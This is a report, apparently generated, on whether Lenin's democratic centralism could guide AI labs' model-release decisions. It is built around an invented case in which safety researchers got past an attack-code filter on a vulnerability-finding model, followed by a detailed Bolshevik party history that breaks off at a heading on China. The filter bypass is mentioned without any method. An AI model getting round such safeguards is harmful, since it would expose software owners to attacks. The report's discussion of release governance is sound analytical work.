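# Democratic centralism as a governance model for AI labs

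## The question, the three decision rules and what counts as a better safety decision

Democratic centralism is the rule by which the Bolsheviks, the Russian revolutionaries who took power in 1917, ran their party. Members could argue freely until the party made a decision. After that, every member had to help carry it out, including those who had voted against it. The decisions of higher party bodies also bound the lower ones. Communist parties in many countries later adopted the rule, and the Chinese party still professes it. The companies that build the most capable AI models have a similar problem. Their staff disagree about whether a model is safe to release, but the company still has to decide what to do. Would open debate followed by a binding decision lead to safer choices than the alternatives?

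In an invented example, a developer has finished testing a new model that finds security holes in software far better than its predecessor did. The company plans to sell access to it behind a filter that should block requests for attack code. Three of the twelve researchers on the safety team have got past the filter in trials, and they expect outsiders to manage it too. They want six more weeks. The other nine think getting past the filter takes rare expertise, and that a launch with close monitoring is safe enough. Somebody now has to make a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available outside the company and with what stated safeguards. The company has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they require and who approves a release. The framework doesn't settle the matter, because it requires adequate safeguards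 and the researchers disagree about whether these safeguards are adequate.

Only the details are invented. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones. Several employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold models back even if doing so hurts the company. These anonymous sources are enough to show that the argument is going on, but not what share of the staff agrees with them.

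### Terms from the party

Democratic centralism includes a chain of command as well as a rule about debate. *Why China Succeeds* (2026), a paper sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party, describes a chain in which the individual member defers to the party organisation, the lower body to the higher one, and the whole party to its Central Committee.

In Lenin's theory, a vanguard party is a disciplined organisation of committed revolutionaries that leads a larger class. It needs discipline largely because a small group can't easily lead a very large one if its own members are divided.

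A faction is an organised group inside a party with its own platform and discipline. Three researchers who separately object to a launch are not a faction, but they would become one if they drew up a joint programme and agreed to act together on it whatever the company decided.

Unity of action is every member's duty to support, or at least not obstruct, a specific action the party has decided on. In an AI lab, that could mean a duty to help with Monday's launch, which is much narrower than a duty to agree with the company about AI safety.

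### Three ways to decide

The binding-decision model applies the party rule to a company. Debate is open, a defined body decides, and everyone then carries out the decision. In the invented case, a release committee of nine hears the three researchers, and anyone else in the company may send in evidence. The committee votes six to three to launch. The researchers then help patch the filter and watch the logs for misuse, without stalling.

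Under the consensus model, a release goes ahead only if no designated reviewer maintains an objection. This is a lower bar than unanimous approval because reviewers don't have to actively support the release. If one of the three researchers is a designated reviewer, that person can block the launch until the company fixes the filter, restricts access to customers it trusts or persuades the reviewer to drop the objection. If none of them is, they have no more power than any other employee to stop the launch, and their best hope is to persuade a reviewer who can.

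In the executive model, one person decides after taking whatever advice they want. The chief executive might spend an afternoon watching the researchers break the filter, read a one-page summary from the researchers' manager, or ask nobody. The model is quick, but its results depend heavily on who holds the job.

Actual developers mix these arrangements, so the three models are best read as pure types.

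### Who decides, and what the losers may do

Democratic centralism combines two rules that a company can choose separately. The voting rule sets who decides and by what vote. The discipline rule sets what the people who lost the vote may say and do afterwards.

Businesses have long used a discipline rule without a voting rule. *Agree and Commit, Disagree and Commit* (2006), a recorded talk from Stanford eCorner, recommends the maxim in its title and credits it to Scott McNealy, a founder of Sun Microsystems. The speaker describes debate that continues after a decision as the most corrosive thing that can happen in a company. But the maxim doesn't specify who should decide, so a chief executive who consults nobody can demand commitment as easily as a committee that has spent a month listening.

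Appeal courts use the opposite arrangement. The judges vote, the majority's ruling binds the parties, and the judges who lost publish their reasons for disagreeing. A developer could likewise let the committee vote and print the minority's objection in the document that accompanies the model.

Discipline also comes in degrees. A company might require the three researchers only to do their assigned work and not sabotage the launch. It might also tell them to stop arguing inside the company, to stay silent outside it, or to defend the launch in public as though they had voted for it. People have used the name "democratic centralism" for more than one of these demands. Lenin (1906), in *Freedom to Criticise and Unity of Action*, allowed criticism "so long as this does not disturb the unity of a definite action", while *Why China Succeeds* describes "unconditional collective adherence" once the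 party has decided. If a lab announced only that it was adopting democratic centralism, its staff would not know which of these demands it was making.

Formal dissent gives the losing side more room to object without giving it a veto. Dissenters carry out the decision but record an objection that a higher authority must answer. The three researchers would file their evidence about the filter with, say, the board of directors, which would have to respond, and then go back to watching the logs. What else safety staff may say, and to whom, is already disputed. CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three of its own researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Those researchers say the dismissals will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

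Separating the voting rule from the discipline rule also prevents an unfair comparison. The binding-decision model specifies both, while the consensus and executive models specify only who decides. A chief executive, for example, may forbid criticism after a decision or tolerate it. If a lab using the binding-decision model made good decisions, they might result from the open debate before the vote, while the obedience afterwards might add nothing or even do harm. Testing this would require comparing that lab with one that had the same debate and committee but looser discipline.

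### Whether anyone has proposed it

Nobody appears to have proposed democratic centralism by name for an AI lab. Searches of the web, research preprints and the news turned up no such proposal. They may have missed an obscure forum post or an essay in Chinese, but the idea has no visible following.

The closest proposals address the democratic half of democratic centralism. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers companies that train frontier models a set of options for democratising their governance structures, arguing that conventional corporate models suit this technology badly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues for democratic governance of AI, especially for decisions that affect whole societies, and cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as early attempts to involve the public. Public involvement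 in decisions about AI is different from requiring staff to comply with a decision after a vote.

*Open AI* (2026), a blog post on an OpenAI policy paper, uses Leninist vocabulary when it calls the AI companies a "tech vanguard" that wants to shape a common vision of the future. The post comments on their ambitions and doesn't suggest that they should adopt Bolshevik discipline. There is no existing proposal for the binding-decision model at an AI lab, so this report has to build the case for it from its parts.

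### What counts as a better decision

We judge release procedures on five measures: how often they wrongly release a model, how often they wrongly withhold one, how much delay they cause, how faithfully people carry out the safeguards, and how quickly the company finds and reverses a mistake.

Wrongful release means releasing a model that the company should have held back. Wrongful withholding means holding back a model that was safe enough to release. The rates are:

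- wrongful release rate = unsafe models released ÷ all unsafe models considered
- wrongful withholding rate = safe models held back ÷ all safe models considered

A model is "unsafe" here if it would be unsafe to release with the safeguards available, so releasing it with a weak filter can be wrong even if the same model would be safe to release with a strong one.

Suppose a company makes fifty release decisions, and ten of the models are unsafe. It releases two of those ten and holds back eight of the forty safe ones, so its wrongful release rate and its wrongful withholding rate are both 20 percent. A company that never releases anything has a wrongful release rate of zero and a wrongful withholding rate of 100 percent, so neither rate means much without the other.

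Equal rates don't imply equal harm, either. Suppose the company tightens its procedure, so that it releases one unsafe model instead of two but withholds eighteen safe models instead of eight. The change reduces total harm only if one wrongful release does more damage than ten wrongful withholdings. That seems easy to believe for a model that could help someone attack a hospital network, but not for a slightly better spreadsheet assistant. The answer also depends on whose losses count. Shareholders bear much of the loss from withholding, while strangers may bear most of the harm from a bad release. Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, so those directors have a legal reason to count both. No decision rule can establish how many wrongful withholdings are as bad as one wrongful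 release, but it does determine whose judgment on that question the company uses.

"Should have held back" needs a standard too. The fairer test is whether the evidence people in the company had on the day, taken together, showed the risk to be acceptable. Judging by what happened afterwards rewards luck, because a reckless launch that nobody exploits would count as a good decision. If the three researchers knew how to break the filter and the committee never heard about it, the release was wrongful and the procedure was at fault, even though every committee member acted sensibly on what they knew. If nobody in the company had any sign of the weakness, a different decision rule would probably not have helped.

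Delay is the time between the end of planned testing and the decision. A launch that slips six weeks and then goes ahead counts as delay, while a safe model that is never released counts as wrongful withholding. Delay also reduces safety when the model would have helped defenders, for example by finding software holes before attackers do. Holding a model back doesn't remove all the risk, since the company may go on using it internally. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The two error rates cover only decisions about external release, so they don't measure the risk from internal use.

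The fourth measure is whether the lab carries out the decision after the vote. A decision to release behind a filter, with monitoring and a cap on new accounts, achieves little if the monitoring team is two people short and someone lifts the cap in the second week to please a customer. A decision to withhold fails if a manager quietly gives a partner access. If unity of action improves any of the measures, it should improve this one.

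The fifth is the time from a mistaken decision to its correction. It includes how long someone takes to notice the mistake and how long the company takes to withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards. If anyone can download the model, there may be no correction, because copies stay out of the company's reach. A company can correct a mistaken withholding by releasing the model late, but the mistake is much harder to notice because withholding a safe model doesn't produce the victims and headlines that a bad release can. A company will therefore tend to learn more about its wrongful releases than its wrongful withholdings, and may become more cautious or more complacent depending on which failures it sees.

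Strict discipline could easily improve the fourth measure and worsen the fifth. The three researchers know better than anyone how the filter breaks, so they are the most likely to spot the first real attack. A rule that gets them to work on the monitoring is useful, but if it also leads them to believe the argument is over, they may hesitate to report that they were right.

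## How Lenin's rule of free criticism and united action was designed

Democratic centralism began as a way for an illegal and quarrelsome party to act together. Russian socialists founded the Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party, from which the Bolsheviks later emerged, in 1898. *The Leninist Party and Democratic Centralism* (Stockton, 1998), an essay defending the rule, describes how the police soon arrested most of the party's leaders and left it in fragments by 1900. Local groups fared no better, and in 1895 the police had arrested the entire leadership of Lenin's own circle in St Petersburg as it was about to publish the first issue of a newspaper.

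In *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin (1902) proposed a small, strictly secret core of experienced and dependable workers, with trusted representatives in the main regions. He wrote that police raids had cleared out the local study circles so thoroughly that workers had lost literally all their leaders and nobody could give the work continuity. The core would handle the most secret tasks, while the trade unions, reading circles and other groups around it could stay as loose and open as possible.

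The phrase "democratic centralism" doesn't appear in this book, though people often trace the idea to it. The historian Lars Lih argues in *Democratic centralism* (2013) that if Lenin had used the phrase in 1902, it would have been to say that democratic centralism was impossible underground. Voters need to know who the candidates are and what they have done, and a secret organisation has to hide both. Lenin's later opponents agreed. One of them, Pavel Akselrod, complained in early 1905 that elections in the underground gave clever police provocateurs a way in.

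### The split of 1903 and Luxemburg's objection

The party's second congress, in 1903, was supposed to unite its scattered committees but split them into two camps. Lenin wanted every member to take part personally in a party organisation. Julius Martov, until then his ally, would also accept people who only worked under an organisation's direction. Martov won that vote, but a quarrel over posts did more to divide the party.

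Lenin (1930), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, an article written in 1904 and first published after his death, counted 51 votes at the congress. His group had 24, and three other groups shared the other 27. Seven of those 27 then left, which gave his 24 a majority over the 20 who stayed. "Bolshevik" comes from the Russian word for majority, and "Menshevik", the name of Martov's side, from the word for minority. The new majority re-elected only three of the six editors of the party newspaper, *Iskra*. The losing side refused to work under the central bodies until the other three returned. Within about a year, Lenin's opponents controlled the newspaper and the party's ruling council, and his supporters had lost the Central Committee.

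That is Lenin's side of the story, and he was angry when he wrote it. Still, it helps explain why he insisted that a congress decision binds everyone, including leaders, until another congress changes it.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born Marxist active in Germany, was more worried about the leaders. Her *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy* (1904) attacked the book Lenin had written about the congress. She argued that if a Central Committee could appoint and dissolve every local committee, it would become "the only thinking element in the party". As evidence, she argued that the big recent changes in Russian tactics had come from below, through a general strike in St Petersburg in 1896, student demonstrations there in 1901, and a strike in Rostov-on-Don in 1903 that grew into political protest without anyone planning it. Leading bodies, she thought, tended to perfect whatever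 had worked last. In her view, the German party had become so good at parliamentary campaigning that many members wouldn't discuss what to do if Germany abolished general suffrage.

Luxemburg therefore wanted local sections to be free to act on their own initiative. If she was right that a party discovers its tactics in the course of the struggle, strict obedience to the centre makes the party less likely to learn that the centre is mistaken, because nobody tries the alternatives. She did not object to majority rule itself, but she thought it needed a large body of politically experienced workers and enough public freedom for them to use a press and hold congresses. Russia had only the beginnings of such a body of workers, and its police state ruled out that freedom.

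Lenin sent his reply to the German journal that had printed her article, but its editor, Karl Kautsky, refused to publish it. In the reply, Lenin denied that he had ever proposed giving the Central Committee power to organise the local committees. He wrote that the clause had been added by a commission on which his opponents held three of the five seats. He claimed to be defending only what any party needs, which is for members to follow the rules until a congress amends them and for the central bodies to reflect the majority at the congress.

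Lenin has a good case about who wrote the clause, although he admitted that he didn't object when it came before the full congress. He never answered the argument from the strikes. His own complaints partly support Luxemburg, because they show that whoever held the central powers could use them to prevent an appeal to the members. By his account, the Central Committee, which he no longer controlled, dissolved one of its regional bureaus for demanding a new congress, and the party council declared his publishing house to be outside the party.

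### The rules of 1905 and 1906

Some of the freedom Luxemburg thought necessary came in October 1905, when a general strike forced the tsar to promise civil liberties and a parliament, the Duma, with real legislative power. The party could now operate partly in the open and hold internal elections.

The Mensheviks first adopted the phrase "democratic centralism" at a conference in November 1905. McNeal and Elwood (1974), in *Resolutions and decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*, point out that Lenin had not used it before and that it had not appeared in any Bolshevik resolution. Under the Menshevik resolution, all members would help elect the party's institutions, which would serve fixed terms, account for their actions on demand and be open to recall. In return, their decisions would bind members, and no lower body could carry out a decision that contradicted a higher body's.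 A month later, the Bolsheviks called the principle "indisputable" and gave elected leaders full powers of "ideological and practical leadership", subject to recall, publicity and strict accountability.

In late December 1905 the two factions merged their leaderships, but by January the merged leaders disagreed over whether to take part in the early stages of the Duma elections. They let members argue about it in the party press and let each local organisation choose its own tactic by majority vote. The minority in each organisation had to follow its choice, so at this stage unity of action was required only within a local organisation.

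The Unity Congress, which met in Stockholm in April 1906, wrote democratic centralism into the party's rules. McNeal and Elwood count 66 Mensheviks and 46 Bolsheviks among its voting delegates. Lenin, writing from memory in *Report on the Unity Congress of the RSDLP* (1906), put the Mensheviks at 62. On either count, the Bolsheviks were well short of a majority.

The new rules made the congress the party's supreme body and required one every year. Half the membership could demand an extra congress within two months, and could organise it themselves if the Central Committee refused to call it. This addressed the abuse Lenin had complained of in 1904. The Mensheviks had wanted to require two-thirds. Lenin knew he couldn't gather that many, and threatened to split the party again if they insisted. The rules also let local organisations run their own internal affairs and publish in their own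 name.

Minority rights were the weakest part of the design. *An Appeal to the Party by Delegates to the Unity Congress* (Lenin, 1906), a statement signed by twenty-six Bolshevik delegates after the congress, says that everyone had agreed on guarantees for all minorities and "all loyal opposition". Yet the rules don't say what those guarantees were. The Bolsheviks had proposed a note to stop local organisations from ejecting dissidents or turning away members of the other faction. The Mensheviks voted it down because, as Lenin recalled their explanation, it was superfluous and self-evident. The Bolsheviks received three of the ten Central Committee seats that the congress filled, and none of the five on the editorial board of the party's newspaper. Lenin hoped that the three would guard the opposition's rights, but admitted that this remained to be seen.

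### Lenin's article of 20 May 1906

Lenin had lost the main votes at Stockholm and needed to know what he could still say about them. The Bolshevik appeal promised that its signatories would submit to the congress's decisions but fight "ideologically" against those they thought wrong. On 11 May, Lenin and a leading Menshevik, Fyodor Dan, reported on the congress to 300 party members in St Petersburg. The Mensheviks proposed that members should criticise its decisions only at party meetings. Lenin moved an amendment to allow criticism in the press and at public meetings too, and the meeting passed it with 39 votes against.

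The Central Committee, which had a Menshevik majority, answered with a resolution for the whole party. Members could freely express and advocate their own views in the party press and at party meetings. At public political meetings they should not agitate against congress decisions, and they must not call for action against those decisions or propose resolutions that conflict with them.

In his reply, Lenin argued that limits on criticism should depend on whether it would disrupt something the party was doing, rather than on where the member was speaking. He thought the committee had defined the freedom to criticise too narrowly, because members could attack a decision inside the party but not in front of other workers. He also thought it had defined unity of action too broadly, because it barred members from criticising any congress decision at public meetings, even if no one was carrying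 it out yet.

| What a dissenting member does | Central Committee's resolution | Lenin's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises a decision inside the party | Allowed | Allowed, unless it hampers an action under way |
| Criticises a decision at a public meeting | Members should refrain | Allowed, unless it hampers an action under way |
| Calls inside the party for action against a decision | Not mentioned, and so allowed on Lenin's reading | Barred if it breaks the unity of a definite action |
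| Calls at a public meeting for action against a decision | Barred | Barred if it breaks the unity of a definite action |

Lenin accused the committee of allowing members to call for defiance at party meetings. That was a little unfair, because the resolution mentioned only opinions and views at those meetings, and he took the omission of calls to action as permission for them.

Lenin illustrated his rule with the Duma elections. The party congress had decided to take part in them, and he called taking part "a very definite action". Before the authorities announced an election, members everywhere were free to criticise the decision to take part. Once an election was under way, as one was in Baku at the time, no member anywhere could urge people not to vote. Members also could not criticise the decision during that period, because doing so might lose the party votes.

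The last step of Lenin's example makes the rule stricter. He first says that criticism must be free and that only disruptive calls are forbidden, but the example ends by forbidding criticism too until the election is over.

The restriction applied only to specific actions, not to policies on paper. Lenin gave the example of the congress's land programme, which would have handed the large estates to local councils. Practical measures were a long way off, so Bolsheviks could condemn the plan as loudly as they liked without hindering anything. Members could also debate an armed uprising freely until the call went out, but after that Lenin would permit no criticism "in the heat of battle".

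The silence was also temporary. Lenin wanted open argument because it formed the party's opinion, which the next congress could then turn into a decision. Members who had kept quiet during an election therefore had to be free to criticize again afterwards, or the party would have lost its way of correcting the original decision.

Finally, Lenin protected criticism only "within the limits of the principles of the Party Programme". A member who rejected socialism couldn't claim the right to campaign against it from inside the party. But the "principles" must have covered less than the whole programme, because the programme included the land plan that Lenin was condemning.

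Lenin's article concedes that his principle would sometimes cause disputes but doesn't say who should settle them, which is a serious gap. Somebody has to judge when an action begins and ends, and whether a criticism "makes difficult" its success. If the leaders judge this, they can prohibit criticism permanently by never declaring the action over, and a lab's managers could do the same with a model launch. Lenin was also on the losing side in May 1906, so he had an obvious interest in generous terms for losers. The party banned factions in 1921, when he led it and it was in power.

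The Bolsheviks also broke the rule of united action, although their leader, Lenin, had written the most careful account of that duty. The congress had voted by 64 to 4, with 20 abstentions, to curb the armed robberies of banks and post offices by which Bolshevik groups raised money. McNeal and Elwood note that Lenin was "conveniently out of the room" for the vote, and that the robberies continued until 1910.

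### Whether the rule needed political freedom

Historians and socialists still disagree about whether this design could work outside the unusual conditions of 1906. Lih argues that it couldn't. He relies heavily on Vladimir Nevsky, a former underground Bolshevik organiser who published a history of the party in 1925. Nevsky wrote that the party practised democratic centralism for a little over two years from the end of 1905, until repression drove it underground again, and then again only in 1917 and early 1918. In Lih's summary, the rule worked when the Bolsheviks "were neither being repressed nor repressing others".

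Nevsky is a valuable witness because he lived through these events and wrote before Stalin's version of party history became compulsory. But he may have remembered the good years too fondly. He described party life from the end of 1905 as "complete democracy", but Lenin said in May 1906 that the autonomy of local organisations had so far been "largely a dead letter". Delegates at Stockholm also fought bitterly over credentials, and about 200 workers from Tiflis, in Georgia, signed a protest against their city's delegation.

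Stockton prefers Trotsky's view that there is no fixed balance between democracy and centralism. On this view, democracy should prevail while a party is working out its policy, centralism while it is acting, and democracy again when it reviews what it did. A party under repression can therefore centralise more without breaking the rule. This describes the intended cycle well, but it makes the rule very hard to break, since leaders can justify almost any amount of central control by pointing to the circumstances. The resolutions of 1905 were firmer, and the Bolshevik one allowed departures from fully democratic elections only where the practical obstacles were insurmountable.

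Lih also searched Lenin's collected works for the phrase "democratic centralism" and found it almost only in 1906–07 and 1920–21, with one use in 1915. He concludes that its meanings in the two periods barely overlap. In 1906–07 Lenin mostly meant elections and control from below, and by 1920–21 he mostly meant uniform policy under a ruling party. The editor who introduced Lih's article on the Socialist Worker website thought this went too far, but agreed that Bolshevik practice changed a great deal with outside conditions. The record of the Communist International, the Moscow-led association of communist parties, partly supports both views. Its 1920 congress required member parties to adopt democratic centralism with "iron discipline bordering on military discipline", and justified this by the civil war then under way. But the same congress still defined the principle as one in which lower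 bodies elect the higher ones, so the older meaning survived at least formally.

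## How the rule treated dissenters in practice, 1917 to 1959

On 10 October 1917 the Bolshevik Central Committee met in Petrograd (now St Petersburg) to decide whether to overthrow the government that had replaced the tsar. (Dates for 1917 follow the old Russian calendar, thirteen days behind the Western one.) The minutes in *On the Eve of the Revolution* record ten votes for Lenin's motion for an armed uprising and two against. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, both close associates of Lenin, cast the votes against. The committee then put both men on a new seven-member political bureau meant to guide the party through the coming weeks.

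In a letter written the next day, Zinoviev and Kamenev (1917), in *The Opposition of Zinoviev and Kamenev*, claimed a duty and a right to speak on the question "with full frankness". Some evidence supported their position. Cliff, in *Lenin Calls Up the Insurrection*, a Trotskyist history that quotes the party's minutes at length, counts nineteen district representatives at a meeting in the city on 15 October. Eight thought the workers were ready to fight, six couldn't tell, and five saw no wish to come out.

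On 16 October a larger meeting discussed the uprising again and passed Lenin's motion for it by 20 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Lenin's *Collected Works* gives the count as 19 to 2, with 4 abstentions. Zinoviev then proposed that no action begin until the party had consulted its delegates to the coming Congress of Soviets, the national assembly of workers' and soldiers' councils. His proposal lost by 15 votes to 6, so at least four people who hadn't voted against the uprising wanted to wait.

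Two days later Kamenev published his and Zinoviev's objections in a non-party newspaper. Lenin called the pair strike-breakers in *Letter To Bolshevik Party Members* (Lenin, 1917), and the next day he wrote to the Central Committee to demand their expulsion. The second letter, *Letter To The Central Committee Of The R.S.D.L.P.(B.)* (Lenin, 1927), contains his clearest short version of the rule. Anyone may agitate for or against a strike before the leadership decides on it, but agitating against it afterwards is strike-breaking. He also complained that the decision was secret, so the party couldn't correct the article without telling the government more. Zinoviev replied that ten people had no business settling such a question without asking the party. Lenin answered that the Central Committee decides between congresses.

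Lenin wanted Kamenev and Zinoviev expelled, but the Central Committee refused. On 20 October it accepted Kamenev's resignation by five votes to three and, with six votes in favour, forbade both men to campaign against its policy. Kamenev must have returned to the committee almost at once, because he resigned from it again two weeks later.

The uprising succeeded, so the dissenters were wrong about the main question, but the doubts members raised in private probably improved the plan. Lenin wanted the party to launch the uprising in its own name, and at one stage he wanted to begin in Moscow. Many speakers reported that workers would come out for the soviets but might not for the party. Trotsky, who chaired the Petrograd soviet, organised the uprising through it. Cliff was a Trotskyist, but the reports in the minutes support his conclusion that Trotsky was right about this and Lenin wrong.

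The next quarrel, in November, was about sharing power with the other socialist parties. Lenin's majority gave its opponents an ultimatum to submit. Zinoviev and Kamenev (1917), in *Resignations from the Bolshevik Central Committee*, resigned with several others, protesting that the committee's policy practically ruled out an agreement. Schapiro (1955), in *The Origin of the Communist Autocracy*, describes how quickly this revolt collapsed. Zinoviev recanted within days and got his seat back. Kamenev and three others held out until the end of the month and waited longer for theirs. Solomon Lozovsky fared worst. He kept attacking the government's methods inside the trade unions until the party expelled him, though he later returned and had a successful career.

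A smaller episode that winter mattered more. The Bolshevik members of the Constituent Assembly, the parliament that Lenin was preparing to disperse, elected a steering bureau that included several doubters. Nine days later, on Lenin's proposal, the Central Committee removed the whole bureau without expelling anyone and appointed two reliable men to run the group.

### Brest-Litovsk, 1918

By January 1918 Lenin was himself in the minority. Russia's army was falling apart, and Germany was demanding large territories as the price of peace. Lenin wanted to sign. The Left Communists, a group around Nikolai Bukharin, wanted a revolutionary war against Germany. Trotsky wanted to declare the war over and sign nothing, a formula that people called "no war, no peace". Schapiro gives these votes, with dates now in the Western calendar:

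| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Active party workers | 32 for revolutionary war, 16 for Trotsky's formula, 15 for immediate peace |
| 22 January | Central Committee | 9 to 7 for Trotsky's formula |
| 17 February | Central Committee | 6 to 5 for waiting before offering peace |
| 18 February | Central Committee | 7 to 6 against an immediate offer |
| 18 February, evening | Central Committee | 7 to 6 for an immediate offer |

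Lenin lost four of the five votes on peace with Germany in 1918. The party did not treat the January vote as final, so he could keep raising the question. After the German army resumed its advance, Trotsky changed sides and the Central Committee reversed itself within a day.

A vote on 17 February helps explain the speed. The committee asked its members whether they would sign if the Germans advanced and no revolution broke out in Germany. Only one said he would still refuse, though four abstained. Most of the committee, including Trotsky and Lenin, had therefore agreed beforehand on what evidence would change the policy.

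The delay led to harsher terms from Germany. On 23 February Lenin threatened to leave both the government and the Central Committee if his colleagues rejected them. The committee accepted the terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions, so fewer than half of those present voted for the peace. Trotsky abstained because he was unwilling to fight a war with a split party. Lenin's threat worked because his colleagues doubted that they could manage without him. Few dissenters can make such a threat work, and a leader who can has something close to a veto.

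The party also had incomplete evidence. Lenin argued that the great mass of peasants would vote for peace, even on bad terms. When the government asked 200 soviets for their views that February, 105 chose war and 95 peace. The provincial and village soviets did favour peace, but only by 88 to 80. The full results did not appear for eleven years.

Lenin's opponents behaved much as his 1906 article required. By Schapiro's account, they kept an agreement to say nothing in public until Russia had signed the treaty. They then campaigned openly, with their own newspaper, *Kommunist*, which first appeared on 5 March, two days after the signing. Nobody punished them for this, although the Congress of Soviets had not yet ratified the treaty and someone could have argued that they had spoken out before the action was over.

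A party congress approved the peace in March by 30 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. Schapiro thinks the vote understated the opposition, because the delegates represented only 135,000 of the party's 300,000 members. The congress re-elected Bukharin to the Central Committee by a large vote and refused to let his allies resign, although they stayed away from its meetings for months. This is the best evidence in favor of democratic centralism in the Soviet record, because the party made a desperate decision, changed it when the facts changed, and kept nearly everyone who had opposed it.

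### The trade union debate and the ban on factions

The party held its last open debate on this scale in the winter of 1920 to 1921. With the civil war all but won, it had to decide who should run the factories. Trotsky wanted to absorb the trade unions into the state and use something like army discipline. The Workers' Opposition, led by Alexander Shlyapnikov and Alexandra Kollontai, wanted a national congress of producers, organised through the unions, to elect the body that managed the economy. Lenin and his allies signed the "Platform of Ten", which kept the unions separate from the state but under the party's guidance. A fourth group, the Group of Democratic Centralism, had formed in 1919. Its members, among them Timofei Sapronov and Valerian Osinsky, complained that the leaders had neglected the democratic part of democratic centralism.

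In *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P* and the speeches printed with it, Lenin points out that the party itself published 250,000 copies of the Workers' Opposition's platform. Local organisations then chose their congress delegates according to the platforms they supported. The contest could get bitter. At a Moscow conference in November 1920, the two sides had met at opposite ends of the same floor, which Lenin called a "two-room" arrangement. At the Tenth Congress in March 1921, the Platform of Ten received 336 votes, Trotsky's side 50 and the Workers' Opposition 18.

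Lenin won easily, and the same congress then abolished contests of that kind. While it met, sailors at Kronstadt, the naval base outside Petrograd, were in armed revolt against the government. Lenin argued that the party's enemies were exploiting its divisions, and that the danger inside the country was in some respects greater than the White armies had been.

In *On Party Unity* (1921), the congress dissolved every group that had formed around a platform and made refusal to comply a ground for immediate expulsion. Members could still criticise the party, which the congress called unquestionably necessary, but they had to bring their criticism to the whole membership without first working it out in a group. A critic would therefore face alone a Central Committee that met regularly and had a staff. The congress rejected an amendment by Rafail Farbman, a Democratic Centralist, that would also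 have sent disputed points to general meetings and the press. Lenin had demanded something close to this for himself in 1906.

Lenin's own side had also behaved like a faction. The editorial commentary in Lenin's papers describes a separate meeting of the Platform of Ten's supporters on about 8 March, and links notes from the meeting to a clause that he then wrote into the resolution. This faction therefore seems to have helped draft the ban on all factions.

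The congress kept that clause, the seventh, secret. It allowed a joint meeting of the Central Committee, its alternate members and the party's Control Commission to expel a member of the Central Committee by a two-thirds vote. A Democratic Centralist objected that the committee already had this power. Lenin told him that he didn't understand the party's rules, because only the congress elected the Central Committee and no system of democracy or centralism would let the committee expel its own members. By his own account, Lenin was asking the congress to suspend democratic centralism at the top of the party. He called the clause an extreme measure for a dangerous situation and hoped never to use it.

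A companion resolution restricted ideas as well as organisation. Members could not spread the views of the Workers' Opposition and stay in the party, although they could discuss them in special publications. Lenin thought anyone could see the difference between propaganda and an exchange of opinion. He left it to the Central Committee to decide which was which, so the committee would judge whether criticism of itself was allowed.

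The congress also elected two members of the Workers' Opposition to the Central Committee and promised to examine their proposals against bureaucracy. When Shlyapnikov and others tried to resign, it ordered them to remain at their posts, so they had to keep carrying out a policy they were not allowed to organise against.

There are good reasons to think Lenin didn't mean the ban to last. He justified it by the emergency, and he opposed an amendment from David Ryazanov that would have condemned any future election by platform. Lenin said that members might have to vote by platform if another question like the Brest peace came up, and that one congress couldn't bind the elections to the next. On the other hand, the resolution had no expiry date, and in the same remarks Lenin predicted that platform elections would not recur if the party stayed united. As early as August 1921, he tried to use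 the secret clause to expel Shlyapnikov, but the vote fell short of two-thirds.

The ban on factions looks like an emergency measure adopted with no plan for ending it. Only another congress could lift it, and members who wanted that would have had to win the elections to that congress without organising.

### The defeat of the oppositions, 1923 to 1927

Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922, which put him in charge of the Secretariat. The Secretariat assigned officials to posts across the country, often by "recommending" a candidate whom the local organisation then elected. Provincial secretaries had great influence over who went to party congresses. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the Secretariat. The historian Robert Daniels called this loop a "circular flow of power". Nobody had to falsify votes, because delegates who owed their jobs to the Secretariat,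 and could lose them the same way, knew to vote as it wished.

In October 1923, Trotsky complained that the leadership now appointed local secretaries far more widely than it had in the worst days of the civil war. Forty-six prominent members, including leading Democratic Centralists, signed a similar protest. The leaders allowed a few weeks of fairly open argument in the press, and the opposition found real support in Moscow, especially among students and soldiers. But at a party conference in January 1924, only three of the 128 voting delegates sided with the opposition. The conference condemned the critics for factionalism and published the secret clause of 1921, making the clause a public warning.

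The opposition may have received a low vote because it was unpopular outside the capital, so the congress of December 1925 is better evidence that appointments decided such contests. By then Zinoviev and Kamenev, who had helped Stalin defeat Trotsky, had turned against Stalin. They lost by 559 votes to 65. Zinoviev ran the party in Leningrad (formerly Petrograd), and its delegation backed him almost as solidly as the others backed Stalin. It is hard to believe that the communists of one city all happened to disagree with those everywhere else. After the congress, Stalin's side sent a team to Leningrad to replace its officials, and within weeks the Leningrad organisation supported the majority.

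Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev joined forces in 1926. They tried to reach ordinary members through private meetings and an illegal printing press, which gave the leadership proof that they were a faction. The party expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev in November 1927. A congress the next month expelled Kamenev and dozens of others, along with Sapronov's group. It also made support for the opposition's views incompatible with membership. This was stricter than in 1921, when the party had set aside special publications for discussing forbidden ideas.

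In 1917 Zinoviev and Kamenev exposed their party's plan for an uprising a week before it began, and the Central Committee let them off with a reprimand and the loss of a seat. They were later expelled from the party and readmitted after they recanted, but Stalin had them shot in 1936.

### The Chinese rule and the Lushan conference

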